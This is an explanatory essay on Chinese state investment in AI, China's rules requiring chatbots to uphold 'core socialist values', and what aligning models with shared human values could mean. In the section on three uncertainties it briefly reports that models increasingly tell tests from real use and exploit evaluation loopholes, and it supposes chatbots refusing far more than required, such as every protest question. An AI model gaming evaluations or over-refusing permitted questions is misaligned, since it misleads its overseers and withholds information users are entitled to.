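# Chinese state investment in AI, China's AI rules, and alignment with shared human values

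## What would it mean for AI to be aligned with shared human values?

Aligning an artificial intelligence (AI) system means making it pursue the aims and respect the limits it is meant to have. Most of the debate now concerns large language models ("models" for short), which developers train on large amounts of text to produce text, and which power chatbots and AI agents. People consult these models about medicine, law, history and politics, so a model's aims and limits matter to many people outside the company that sells it.

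China and the United States build most of the leading models. The Chinese state funds AI heavily, and Chinese law obliges companies that offer generative AI to the public to uphold the "core socialist values", a list of twelve that the Chinese Communist Party drew up. Shared human values are values that people or governments across many countries accept. Whether this combination of funding and law makes it less certain that AI will follow them depends on how models come to have values and which values, if any, are shared.

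### How a model acquires values

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by China and some 30 other countries and organisations, divides the making of an AI system into stages. Values can enter a model at several of these stages, but no programmer writes them in line by line.

Values first enter a model through its training text. Developers collect an immense number of examples from across the internet and remove duplicates and some harmful material. In pre-training, the model processes this text for weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more. When the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside it. The resulting "base model" has picked up grammar and facts, along with the text's opinions and omissions. If censors have removed mentions of an event from most Chinese-language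 websites, a model trained on those websites will produce little information about the event, whether or not anyone at the company intended that.

Post-training comes next. Developers train the base model on examples of good answers, then reward outputs that human raters prefer and penalise those they dislike, a method called "reinforcement learning from human feedback". They alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. This stage shapes much of what users notice about a chatbot's character, including its tone and the requests it declines.

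Finally, the company can add filters to the finished service. A separate program scans the user's question or the model's answer and blocks what it detects as forbidden. The filter does not change the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify them, and someone who downloads such a model gets the behavior it learned in training but not the company's filter.

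### The technical question and the political one

Whether an AI system does what it is meant to do is a technical question, and engineers can investigate it without approving of the aim. A model that praises a dictator at every opportunity, exactly as its developer specified, passes the technical test. Who decides what the system is meant to do is a political question that better engineering cannot answer. If anything, better engineering makes that question more important, because a developer with reliable methods can instil bad aims as reliably as good ones.

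In May 2025, more than a hundred experts from around the world wrote the *Singapore Consensus*, a list of technical research priorities for AI safety that leaves out policy. Yang, in *Transnational AI Ethics and Singapore's Position in International Ethical Fragmentation*, doubts that technical research can be separated from policy so easily, because culture and politics shape what people mean by "safety" and "risk". Yang is right that culture and politics shape the goals of the research, but much of the work does not require agreement on those goals. A method for detecting that a model behaves differently when it is being tested, for example, is useful to any kind of government.

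### Three places to look for shared values

The oldest candidate for a statement of shared human values is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted on 10 December 1948. Its 30 articles include the rights to free expression and peaceful assembly. The United Nations says in its edition of the text that the Declaration embodies "universal values that transcend cultures, nations and regions".

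The Chinese philosopher P.C. Chang had a large part in writing the Declaration, as vice-chairman of the drafting commission under Eleanor Roosevelt. Roth (2022), in *P.C. Chang and the Quest for a Global Ethic*, recounts that the commission's secretary, John Humphrey, considered Chang and the Lebanese philosopher Charles Malik the Declaration's main architects. Chang wanted a text that people of any faith or none could accept, so he opposed phrases such as "Man was created in the image of God". For the first article he proposed the Confucian idea of *ren*, sympathy for others, as something all humans have, and the drafters rendered it as "conscience". Lucas Tse, in the Oxford Centre for Intellectual History's *Chinese have no concept of human rights*, argues that these mixed origins made the Declaration more universal, because a single justification would have been easy to dismiss as Western.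 However, Chang represented the Republic of China, whose Nationalist government lost the mainland to the Communists the year after the Declaration was adopted, and history books on the mainland have largely left him out.

A candidate closer to the subject is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2021. The text rests on human rights law and covers the whole life of an AI system, from research to disposal. Its signatories agreed that:

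- nobody should use AI for social scoring (rating citizens by their conduct) or for mass surveillance;
- humans should make the final decision where the effects may be irreversible or a matter of life and death;
- people should know when an AI system has informed a decision about them;
- designers should make it possible to audit AI systems and trace how they work.

All 193 UNESCO member states, including China, adopted the organisation's recommendation on AI ethics, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. China also helped write it. Yi Zeng, director of the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, was one of the 24 experts who prepared the draft and later represented China in the talks between governments, according to the centre's *Supporting the Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on AI Ethics* (2022).

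Those talks give some idea of how deep the agreement went. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) records that Iran and Russia wanted to delete a reference to the "precedence of human rights", which the other delegations kept. It lists no Chinese objection to the phrase, but it leaves several objectors to other passages unnamed, so China's silence is weak evidence of enthusiasm. Russia obtained the words "on a voluntary basis", and no state has to apply the Recommendation. Some delegates preferred to keep to the rights already in the Universal Declaration, and the compromise was to stop calling access to information a right but keep the rights language for privacy.

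The United States, which had left UNESCO in 2017, was not among the 193 and followed the negotiations as an observer. It rejoined in 2023, then announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of December 2026, according to UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025). The White House objected to the agency's "divisive social and cultural causes" and to the UN's development goals, which it called a "globalist, ideological agenda". On this one text, China is therefore formally closer to the international consensus than the United States is, regardless of what either government does in practice.

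Treaties and declarations record the values that governments accept, which can differ from those their citizens accept, especially where citizens cannot vote the government out. Surveys measure citizens' values more directly and can find agreement that no treaty records. The World Values Survey has put similar questions to samples of people in many countries since 1981. However, respondents may understand a word such as "democracy" differently, or may not feel free to answer honestly. Another weakness is that a majority in every country could favour mistreating a minority.

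### The Party's values and the "common values of humanity"

The Communist Party set out the core socialist values at its 2012 congress, in three groups of four. The goals for the nation are prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony. The values for society are freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law. The virtues for the individual citizen are patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness. A liberal from any country could endorse most of these values, so an outsider learns rather little from the list alone. The dispute is over what the words mean and who may interpret them.

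In April 2013, the Chinese Communist Party's General Office sent officials an internal notice warning against seven "false ideological trends". ChinaFile's *Document 9* (2013) is an English translation of the text, which a Chinese-language magazine in the United States obtained. One of the seven trends was Western constitutional democracy, with its separation of powers and independent courts, and another was the Western idea of a free press. A third was the promotion of "universal values", by which the Party meant the claim that Western freedom, democracy and human rights hold for everyone at all times. The Party accused advocates of that claim of distorting its own promotion of "democracy, freedom, equality, justice, rule of law". All five terms are among the twelve core values, so the Party was asserting its own meaning for them against the one common abroad. ChinaFile's editors were confident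 that the document was authentic but unsure whether it expressed the view of the whole leadership or of a faction, although the notice itself carries the leadership's approval.

Later public statements are gentler but keep the same reservation. In *Working Together to Forge a New Partnership of Win-win Cooperation*, a speech to the UN General Assembly, Chinese president Xi Jinping (2015) named six "common values of all mankind" (peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom) and defended every country's right to choose its own social system and path of development. In Xinhua's *Xi calls for promoting common values of humanity* (2021), he said the common values should enter "the practice of individual countries" in a way that serves each country's people. In March 2023, in remarks on the website of China's State Council, he urged countries not to impose their own values or models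 on others. China Daily (2025) likewise paired the six values with respect for the paths that different peoples have chosen.

Some Chinese readers took the 2015 speech as a step towards accepting universal values. Wang Tingyou, a professor of Marxism at Renmin University in Beijing, wrote *"Common Values" Are Not the West's So-called "Universal Values"* (2016) to correct them. The paper traces common values to needs and interests that all people happen to have. According to the English summary of Wang's argument in the Wilson Center's *Chinese Values vs Western Values*, universal values would apply to every nation and class and never change. In practice, if freedom of expression is a universal value, foreigners can hold the Chinese government to the same standard as the French government. If it is a common value that each country realises in its own way, the Chinese government judges its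 own performance. The term "human rights" does not appear among the twelve core values or Xi's six.

Several bodies turn the Party's aims into money, rules and tests:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content and generative AI.
- TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, turns broad AI rules into technical tests.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the economic planning agency.
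- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees manufacturing, telecommunications and the software industry.
- The National People's Congress (NPC) is the legislature, and its laws rank above the measures that ministries and regulators issue.

### Whether any set of values is really shared

A sceptic could argue from the history of these texts that governments that sign the same sentence may have agreed only on its wording. The Universal Declaration allows legal limits on rights for the sake of morality, public order and the general welfare "in a democratic society", and China's government calls its own system democratic. Yang argues that China's official morality starts from the legitimacy of Party rule and the unity of the nation, which no other country can take as its own starting point. Document 9, by contrast, treats universal values as one civilisation's values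 presented as everyone's. On this view, an AI system "aligned with shared human values" would be aligned with the values of whoever wrote the specification.

Disagreement between today's governments is real, but it does not show that the people they govern have no values in common. Some sceptics tend to treat the dispute as one between Chinese and Western culture, which fits the historical record badly. Chang held that freedom of speech had deep roots in Chinese thought, even without Western institutions to express it. Tse describes school students in Chongqing who marched in 1946 to demand that the Nationalist government guarantee human rights, and notes that the Communists, then in opposition, often invoked human rights against the same government.

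The better reply requires agreement on less. In Roth's reconstruction, Chang began in 1948 with what people reject, because they agree more readily on what is cruel or unjust than on what a just society looks like. Prohibitions of torture and slavery are the standard examples. Roth concedes that the exact minimum remains contested, and describes the consensus more as a possible convergence between traditions than as an existing fact. For AI, a similar minimum would be a short list of things no system should do or help with, plus a requirement that humans keep the final say in life-and-death decisions. Much of UNESCO's text on social scoring, surveillance and human oversight takes this form.

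Such a minimum is worth having, and it may be nearly all that cooperation on the gravest dangers needs. But it covers little of everyday use. Most of what people ask a chatbot for, including political information, falls between atrocities that everyone condemns and harmless, uncontroversial requests. Governments can also disagree about how to apply even a clear prohibition, such as whether a particular network of cameras violates an agreed ban on "mass surveillance."

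### Three uncertainties

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what happened at a banned protest and why people joined it, and the chatbot replies that it cannot discuss the subject. An observer trying to judge whether the chatbot is aligned with shared human values faces three separate uncertainties.

One uncertainty is which values are chosen. A developer may have made a chatbot refuse a question because a regulator required it. The system then works as intended but conflicts with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, under which everyone may seek and receive information. With a chatbot from an American company, the company's own staff might make the choice, and the public may know no more about their reasons. When a government publishes the values it demands, outsiders can be more certain which values were chosen and also more certain that they dislike them.

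Another question is whether the system has learned the values its developer chose. The developer may have wanted the chatbot to refuse only requests for help organising an illegal march. If post-training rewarded refusals too freely, the model may avoid every question about protests, even those in other countries a century ago. It might also refuse a question in one language and answer it in another. Testing before release should catch such errors, but Bengio and colleagues warn that this testing has become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the evaluation.

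The last question is whether outsiders can check. The user cannot tell from the refusal alone whether the training text lacked the event, post-training taught the model to avoid it, or a filter blocked an answer the model had already produced. With an open-weight model, researchers can run their own copy and compare it with the official service. If only the service refuses, the likely cause is a filter or some other addition by the company. But the published weights do not include the training text or the instructions to the raters. A refusal at least alerts the user that something is missing. If the chatbot had given a fluent account of the protest that left out the arrests, a user who did not already know about them would have had no reason to look further.

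## How much does the Chinese state invest in AI?

The Chinese state probably puts tens of billions of dollars a year into AI, more than governments in the United States spend but much less than American companies do. A more precise figure is hard to give because the money passes through investment funds, state banks, city budgets and state-owned companies, and each published total counts a different part of it over a different period. The amount matters for shared values because higher state spending means a larger share of the world's AI comes from companies under the Party's rules, and it may make those companies more dependent on officials.

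### The plans

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, adopted the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China the "world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. According to *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, the plan included joint research by universities and companies, recruitment of specialists, new laws and norms, and publicity to make the public enthusiastic about AI. In August 2025 the State Council issued guidance for "AI Plus", an initiative to spread AI through the rest of the economy (Caixin Global, *Beijing's Plan to Unlock AI's Economic Potential*, 2025).

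The 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, came out in March 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in it, up from six in the 2021 plan. The plan extends AI Plus to science, industry, culture, public services and government, and provides for national computing clusters, government purchases of computing services and cheaper computing for small companies. Yet in *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), the equity analyst Chen Changhua found its tone on AI "remarkably subdued". Both readings are fair, because the plan gives AI a large role in the economy but contains very little on pursuing human-level AI, for which it only encourages "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI". In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution likewise told a US congressional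 committee that Chinese policymakers want AI as a tool and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence.

China's five-year plans set a direction but include few spending figures. Tracing the money requires looking at the funds, banks and local governments that carry out the plans.

### Guidance funds

Much of the money flows through government guidance funds, which buy shares in companies in industries the government favours. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual structure. A government agency makes the investment decisions and keeps a veto. Part of the capital comes from tax revenue and land sales, and the rest comes from outside investors. Officials call the outside money "social capital", but much of it also belongs to the state, because the investors are often state-owned companies or state banks.

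The agency rarely picks companies directly. Beraja and colleagues found that 73 percent of the money went first into other funds, some of which invested in further funds. In the newest national fund, a national company finances regional funds, which finance smaller funds. Private venture capitalists typically run the smaller funds and choose the companies.

State money became more important as other investors pulled out. Deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8 percent of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 to about 20 percent in 2023, as relations with the United States worsened, according to Leia Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Chinese regulators also restricted the wealth-management products that had supplied most domestic private funding, and their 2021 campaign against the big internet companies frightened off other investors. A change in the rules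 for public budgets also contributed, according to *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026), which dates the rapid growth of government venture capital to 2014. By 2025 state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 percent of the capital committed to Chinese private equity, up from just under 79 percent in 2021, according to Zerone data cited in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Wency Chen, 2026).

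The central government's main funds for chips and AI, with the sizes that Wang gives, are these:

| Fund | Launched | Size (billion yuan) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Big Fund", first round | 2014 | 138.7 | Chip makers and their suppliers |
| "Big Fund", second round | 2019 | 204 | The same |
| "Big Fund", third round | 2024 | 344 | The same, with more for AI chips |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | January 2025 | 60 | AI companies, from computing and data to robots |
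| National venture capital guidance fund | 2025 | 100 | Young companies in several technologies |

The Big Fund, formally the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, gets its money mainly from the Ministry of Finance and the China Development Bank, a state bank. It helped build up SMIC, which makes chips designed by other companies, the memory maker YMTC, and suppliers of chip-making machinery such as NAURA. By February 2023 it owned minority stakes in at least 74 Chinese semiconductor companies, according to Recorded Future. Its three rounds total 687 billion yuan, or nearly $100 billion. The third alone ($47.5 billion) is close to the $52.7 billion that the US Congress set aside for semiconductors in the CHIPS and Science Act. Wang warns against reading too much into this similarity. The American money is a fixed package of grants and tax credits, whereas the Big Fund buys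 shares, and Chinese chip companies receive tax breaks and other subsidies on top. Chips also go into phones and cars, so only part of the Big Fund is spending on AI.

The Ministry of Finance and MIIT set up the National AI Industry Investment Fund days after Washington tightened its controls on chip exports. Some of its 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) came out of the Big Fund's third round, so anyone who adds the two together counts that part twice. On 19 October 2026 an MIIT official, Wei Wei, announced that the fund had invested in a group of high-quality projects. Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) lists the three direct investments on the public record:

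- about 980 million yuan in the first funding round of DeepSeek, the Hangzhou model developer, which valued the company at 350 billion yuan;
- a share of a round that valued Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, at $35 billion;
- 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.14 percent of the Chinese business of Kling AI, the video-generation model of the company Kuaishou.

The DeepSeek and Kling investments come to 2.4 billion yuan, or 4 percent of the fund. The DeepSeek money would buy about 0.3 percent of the company at that valuation. The fund may have made other, undisclosed investments or put money into smaller funds, but after 21 months the 60 billion yuan is still a better measure of what it can spend than of what it has spent. Its founders also wanted it to back early-stage ventures, but these three businesses are not early-stage.

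The gap between headline and actual size is even larger for the national venture capital fund. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, lists a "$138 billion state VC fund" in its timeline of 2025. That is one trillion yuan, ten times the fund's actual size. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025) quotes the fund's official purpose, to "drive nearly one trillion yuan in regional and private capital" towards technology companies. The trillion is therefore the amount officials hope other investors will invest over the fund's twenty-year lifetime. The fund's regional sub-funds have signed more than 25 deals so far, some in quantum technology and pharmaceuticals.

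### Loans, subsidies and state computing

State banks lend more than the funds invest. In January 2025 Bank of China, one of the biggest, announced at least one trillion yuan of financial support over five years for AI companies and their suppliers. Small and medium-sized technology companies of all kinds had 3.27 trillion yuan in outstanding loans at the end of 2024, according to China Banking News. Paul Triolo, writing for DigiChina, gives a figure of 3.63 trillion a year later. Borrowers have to repay these loans, so the state's contribution is the lower interest and the losses its banks are willing to bear. Nobody seems to have estimated either amount for AI.

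Local governments also provide subsidies. Shenzhen, for example, created a 10 billion yuan fund for AI and robotics. Charles Sun of Yale, also in DigiChina's forum, cites reports that energy subsidies have cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. The Ministry of Finance has proposed that, when comparing bids, public buyers treat domestic products as if they were 20 percent cheaper. The state also buys AI itself, and Beraja and colleagues estimate government purchases at $5.6 billion a year.

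The state also plans computing capacity and pays for part of it. A programme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing" was supposed to steer data centres to western provinces, where electricity is cheap. The new Five-Year Plan continues work on a national network that would pool computing power and send tasks to data centres with spare capacity.

Direct spending on AI research is the hardest kind of state investment to measure. The government budgeted 1.24 trillion yuan for science and technology in 2025, but that covers every field. Recorded Future reviewed the budgets of the main science foundation and of three AI institutes at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and concluded with low confidence that the central government spends several billion dollars a year on AI research.

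### How the best-known totals came about

Articles on Chinese AI often quote the total size of the guidance funds, 7.7 trillion yuan, or about $1.1 trillion. The research firm Zero2IPO calculated this by adding up the registered capital of all 2,178 guidance funds at the end of 2024. Registered capital is money investors have committed but may not have paid in. The total also includes public-private partnerships that build infrastructure. Wang notes that without these, 2,023 funds hold commitments of 6.44 trillion yuan, against a target of 10.39 trillion. The funds invest in every industry the government favours, not just AI.

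The usual figure for AI alone is $184 billion, which appears in Stanford's 2026 AI Index. Stanford HAI took it from the 2024 paper by Beraja and colleagues, economists at MIT, Harvard and Oxford. They listed 1,863 government funds and used company registration records to trace the money through up to four layers of ownership, until they could link more than 90 percent of it to companies that make or sell something. They identified AI companies by searching each company's registered business description for keywords, which included "artificial intelligence" and "facial recognition" but also "big data", "robotics" and "automation". Of the 80 million businesses in the database, 1.4 million matched. Government funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 of them between 2000 and 2023, through more than 20,000 transactions.

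The keywords define AI companies broadly. A factory-equipment maker with "automation" in its registration counts as an AI company, and everything the state invested in it counts as AI investment. MIIT counted just over 6,600 AI companies in all of China in June 2026, fewer than Beraja and colleagues found among government-backed companies alone. Recorded Future also says the $184 billion may be an overestimate. But the figure understates total state support for AI, because it leaves out bank loans, subsidies and purchases, and stops before the three national funds of 2024 and 2025.

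The $184 billion is spread over 24 years, which averages less than $8 billion a year. Most of the transactions took place after 2013, so Recorded Future divides the total by the eleven years from 2013 to 2023 and gets $16.7 billion a year. Investment grew steadily from 2015, so annual spending towards the end of the period was probably higher still. It is therefore a mistake to compare the whole $184 billion with American investment in a single year, such as 2025.

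*Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), Stanford's summary of the report, omits the $184 billion and reports $912 billion for guidance funds "across industries, including AI". Readers could easily mistake the $912 billion for spending on AI alone.

Bank of America's forecast for 2025 is more useful for a single year. In June 2025, the bank expected AI capital spending in China to reach $84 billion to $98 billion that year, up to 48 percent more than in 2024. Fintech News Hong Kong's *China’s AI Capex to Hit 700 Billion Yuan in 2025* (2025) gives the same total as 600 to 700 billion yuan. Tech Wire Asia (2025) reported that the bank expected $56 billion to come from the government, or 57 to 67 percent of the total, and $24 billion from internet companies.

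This is a forecast, and another from the same year is hard to reconcile with it. China Banking News reported that researchers led by Zhang Yu of Renmin University expected Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, other technology companies and the three big telecoms operators to invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025. That is about $69 billion, nearly three times Bank of America's figure for internet companies. Alibaba's plans alone came to almost 130 billion yuan a year, or $18 billion. The state-owned telecoms operators may account for part of the difference. Whether the AI boom looks mostly corporate or mostly public depends on whether an analyst counts them as companies or as government.

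### The comparison with the United States

American public spending on AI is small by any of these standards. Another chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts $20.4 billion in federal contracts and grants for AI between 2013 and 2024, an average of $1.7 billion a year. American totals also vary with the definition. The federal research budget for AI and information technology together was $11.2 billion in 2025, of which $2.8 billion was for AI outside the main defence agencies. Recorded Future judges that the US federal government may spend slightly more on civilian AI research than China's central government, but that China leads once spending by provinces, cities and guidance funds is included.

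Private investment, by contrast, is much higher in the United States. By Stanford HAI's count of financing rounds, investors put $285.9 billion into private American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of 23 to 1. Stanford HAI notes that this ratio overstates the difference in total spending because China relies so much on public funds. From 2013 to 2025, private investment came to $757 billion in the United States and $132 billion in China. Adding the full $184 billion of public funds raises the Chinese total to only $316 billion, and even that is too high because the two sums overlap.

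These are investments in start-ups and other private companies, but the largest sums in AI now come from big technology companies that fund data centres from their own revenue and borrowing. Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the biggest American companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2 percent of US GDP. Goldman Sachs (2025) expected China's top internet companies to invest more than $70 billion in 2026. The American spending would be about three-fifths of what Chinese guidance funds had raised for all industries in two decades.

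Chinese investors have become much more eager in 2026. AI companies in China raised over 300 billion yuan ($44.7 billion) in the first half of the year, more than in all of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026). One venture capitalist described start-ups that name a price and give investors three days to accept it. Some of this money is presumably public, since the state supplies much of the capital in Chinese private equity. In a round like DeepSeek's, a state fund and private investors may buy the same shares at the same price, so estimates of state investment depend on which purchases are counted.

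### What the money cannot buy

The difference in spending shows most in computing power. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI data centres. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, runs it at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite images, since the units' cooling capacity indicates how much electricity the machines inside can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Cottier and Bye estimated from Huawei's chip sales and the buildings' opening dates that about 113,000 Huawei chips were running there.

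Huawei's chips are less powerful than American ones, so Cottier and Bye converted Horinger's total into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common unit of comparison. They estimated 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

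The 7 percent figure compares two building sites and by itself is weak evidence about the two countries, since China could have spread the same computing over many smaller centres. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, puts the overall American advantage in computing at roughly seven to one. The gap in production is wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each is weaker.

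More public money would do little about this in the short run. China has plenty of electricity and can build data centres quickly, but it is short of advanced chips. US export controls prevent Chinese companies from buying these chips freely. The controls also keep out the best manufacturing equipment, so Chinese factories cannot yet make enough of their own. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in DigiChina's forum that the rest is an engineering problem that the state can hardly speed up. She thinks this is why the Five-Year Plan concentrates on making better use of existing chips.

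### Waste and results

China could make much better use of its data centres. Between 2023 and 2024, local governments and companies proposed more than 500, many of them outside the western provinces where the central government wanted them. Leia Wang reports that many of the new centres have stood idle or run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, and that developers have scrapped more than 100 projects. According to Schaefer, local officials built the centres to meet targets for digital infrastructure, often without asking whether anyone nearby needed the computing or whether the grid could supply the power. The country's scarce chips ended up scattered among small sites that use them inefficiently.

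Large language models multiplied in the same way. By the middle of 2023 Chinese companies had released at least 130, about 40 percent of the world's total, and many were nearly identical. Robin Li, chief executive of the search company Baidu, which had its own model, called this duplication "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power". Humanoid robots came next. MIIT published guidelines for the industry in November 2023, and within two years China had more than 150 manufacturers.

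Wang attributes this herding to how the money reaches companies. When Beijing names a priority, every province wants to show that it has responded, so cities with quite different industries set up funds for the same thing. Local officials change posts every three to five years and need results before they move, and the private managers further down the chain also have short deadlines. As a result, a company can face demands for returns within five years even when its money comes from a fund with a nominal life of twenty.

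Company closures, another common piece of evidence for waste, are weaker evidence than they look. About 80,000 Chinese AI companies closed or deregistered in the past two years, but that is less than 6 percent of the total if China has anything like the 1.4 million AI companies that Beraja and colleagues found with their keywords, and many may never have had much to do with AI.

Wang weighs all this against what the competition achieved. Price wars cut what developers pay to use Chinese models by more than 90 percent. In the first half of 2025, the models on China's public clouds processed nearly five times as much text as in all of 2024, and they have since gained many users abroad. She compares this with China's electric-car industry, where about 500 ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019 with the help of subsidies and about 400 closed after 2020. The survivors had learned to build cheaply,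 and in 2025 one of them, BYD, sold 38 percent more battery-electric cars than Tesla. On this argument, the investors' losses are what it costs to build an industry that can compete anywhere.

Chips weaken the comparison with cars. No foreign government stopped Chinese car makers from buying or making batteries, so they could use subsidies to build factories and produce cars. An AI company with ample funds still has to find computing power, which is harder when a hundred competitors have the same plan. The prices are also ambiguous evidence of efficiency, because better chips and algorithms have made models cheaper to run everywhere, and a company can sell below cost without having become efficient.

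Beraja and colleagues provide better evidence on what the funds achieve. They compared AI companies by the number of software products they had registered. At the time of investment, companies that attracted private venture capital had produced three times as much software as those that attracted government funds. The government-backed companies then grew faster, by around 500 percent by the end of 2023, but they had started from a lower level and did not overtake the others in total output. When a company had both kinds of investor, the government invested first in 71 percent of cases. Private investors were more likely to follow when officials had chosen the company themselves than when the money had come through another fund.

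These results are evidence against the view that officials merely hand money to their friends, but they do not establish that the money caused the growth. Officials may have picked companies that would have grown anyway, or companies to which they later gave contracts. The number of software products is also a poor measure of their quality. Beraja and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the returns justify the cost.

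Chinese models have come close to the American ones with much less computing power. In March 2026 the best American model led by 2.7 percent in the rankings that Lynch cites, and in November Dan Wang put the American laboratories six to nine months ahead. It is doubtful that the state deserves much credit for this, at least in the most famous case, DeepSeek. The company released R1, the model that made its name, on 20 January 2025, the same month the government created its AI fund. The fund invested 980 million yuan in DeepSeek's first funding round, after the company had already proved itself.

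## Does state money shape what Chinese AI systems are built to value?

State money seems to have little effect on the political values of Chinese models, mainly because the law already imposes those values on every company that offers a chatbot to the public. The money more clearly affects where companies locate, how soon they need revenue and which products they develop. State shareholders could still use their position to influence a model, though some ways of doing so are much better supported by evidence than others.

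### Small shares with special rights

The best-documented way for state money to shape these systems is the "special management share", or golden share, a stake of about 1 percent that gives the state far more power than a stake that small normally would. In 2016 China's media regulator advised state groups taking such shares to demand a board seat and the right to review content, according to a Financial Times report in the NZ Herald. The next year the CAC ordered all internet news services to adopt the system, according to the corporate-data company Sayari.

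A fund connected to the CAC bought 1 percent of a central subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and won the right to nominate one of the subsidiary's three directors. AsiaFundManagers reports that the new director, Wu Shugang of the Communist Party, has a say in strategy, acquisitions and the use of profits, and some control over content. In January 2023 an entity under the CAC's fund took 1 percent of an Alibaba subsidiary. The Financial Times's sources said the aim was tighter control over content on Alibaba's video site and web browser. The subsidiary appointed a new director, Zhou Mo, who has the same name as a mid-level CAC official. A student brief from GW Law describes these arrangements as control "or at least the option of it".

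Both companies also develop leading models, including Alibaba's Qwen. ByteDance's Doubao is China's most popular AI app, with 168 million monthly users according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China. But the reported rights concern video, news and browsing, and it is an inference that they extend to model training. For ByteDance the inference is fairly small, since a director with a say in strategy presumably hears about the main AI product. Golden shares are also hard to trace. Chinese company records do not label them, so Sayari (2026) looks for clues such as a 1 percent stake or the sudden arrival of a director with no earlier link to the company.

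The CAC's China Internet Investment Fund, set up with the Ministry of Finance in 2017, also makes ordinary investments in AI companies. Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), a tally of three state funds, counts at least 36 AI companies among the fund's 100 investments, including six that develop large models. The regulator that approves public chatbots therefore has a financial interest in some of the applicants, which could as easily make it lenient towards them as strict. Sina describes the fund's relationship with its companies as purely financial, and 36 of the 100 companies have gone public, as an investor seeking a return would hope.

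### What fund contracts require

The conditions that local officials commonly attach to their money concern the local economy. Wang describes one called *fantou*, which requires a company to bring some of the capital back to the place that provided it. To comply, companies often put resources into visible short-term projects at the expense of longer-term goals.

Local funds have similar stated purposes. Shenyang, an industrial city in the north-east, has a new 1 billion yuan fund for robots and "AI + manufacturing" that is meant to serve the city's existing industries (Yao 2026, *一周产业基金｜银行系AIC加码早期投资；沈阳发布10亿元AI基金*). Another new fund supports an industrial park for weighing instruments in Hengyang. Wency Chen quotes Xi telling investors in July 2026 to invest early, small, for the long term and in "hard technology". That instruction had no ideological content.

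Buy-back clauses put more pressure on founders. More than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals require the company to buy back the investor's shares, with interest, if it misses a target for revenue, valuation or going public. In about two-thirds of cases, the founder is personally liable. Wang reports that funds have begun to pursue founders' personal assets, and that founders who cannot pay end up on a national blacklist of debtors.

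These targets don't concern a model's opinions, but they could make political caution more valuable. Suppose a regulator suspends a chatbot for a month because of an answer about a Party leader. The company misses its revenue target, the investors demand their money back, and the founder may lose their savings. A founder who foresees this has a good reason to make the model refuse more than the rules require. The clauses are well documented, but their effect on refusals is a guess. Any such effect would also apply to companies with only private investors, who use the same clauses.

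### Customers, computing and Party committees

State bodies are also customers, and some are shareholders in their suppliers. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator, has a 26 billion yuan fund that has made 58 investments, about 43 of them in AI, quantum technology and robotics. Sina reports that one quantum-computing company in the fund's portfolio already supplied China Mobile's cloud business, and that the two began joint research after the investment. So a state shareholder can affect what a company works on. A developer hoping to sell to ministries will presumably also build models that ministries like. But it can often do this with a filter or a separate version, leaving the model everyone else uses unchanged.

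Access to computing may give officials more leverage than cash does, because money alone cannot buy enough advanced chips in China. The state's plans for cheaper public computing are documented. Officials could make access depend on a model's political answers, but the idea that they would is conjecture.

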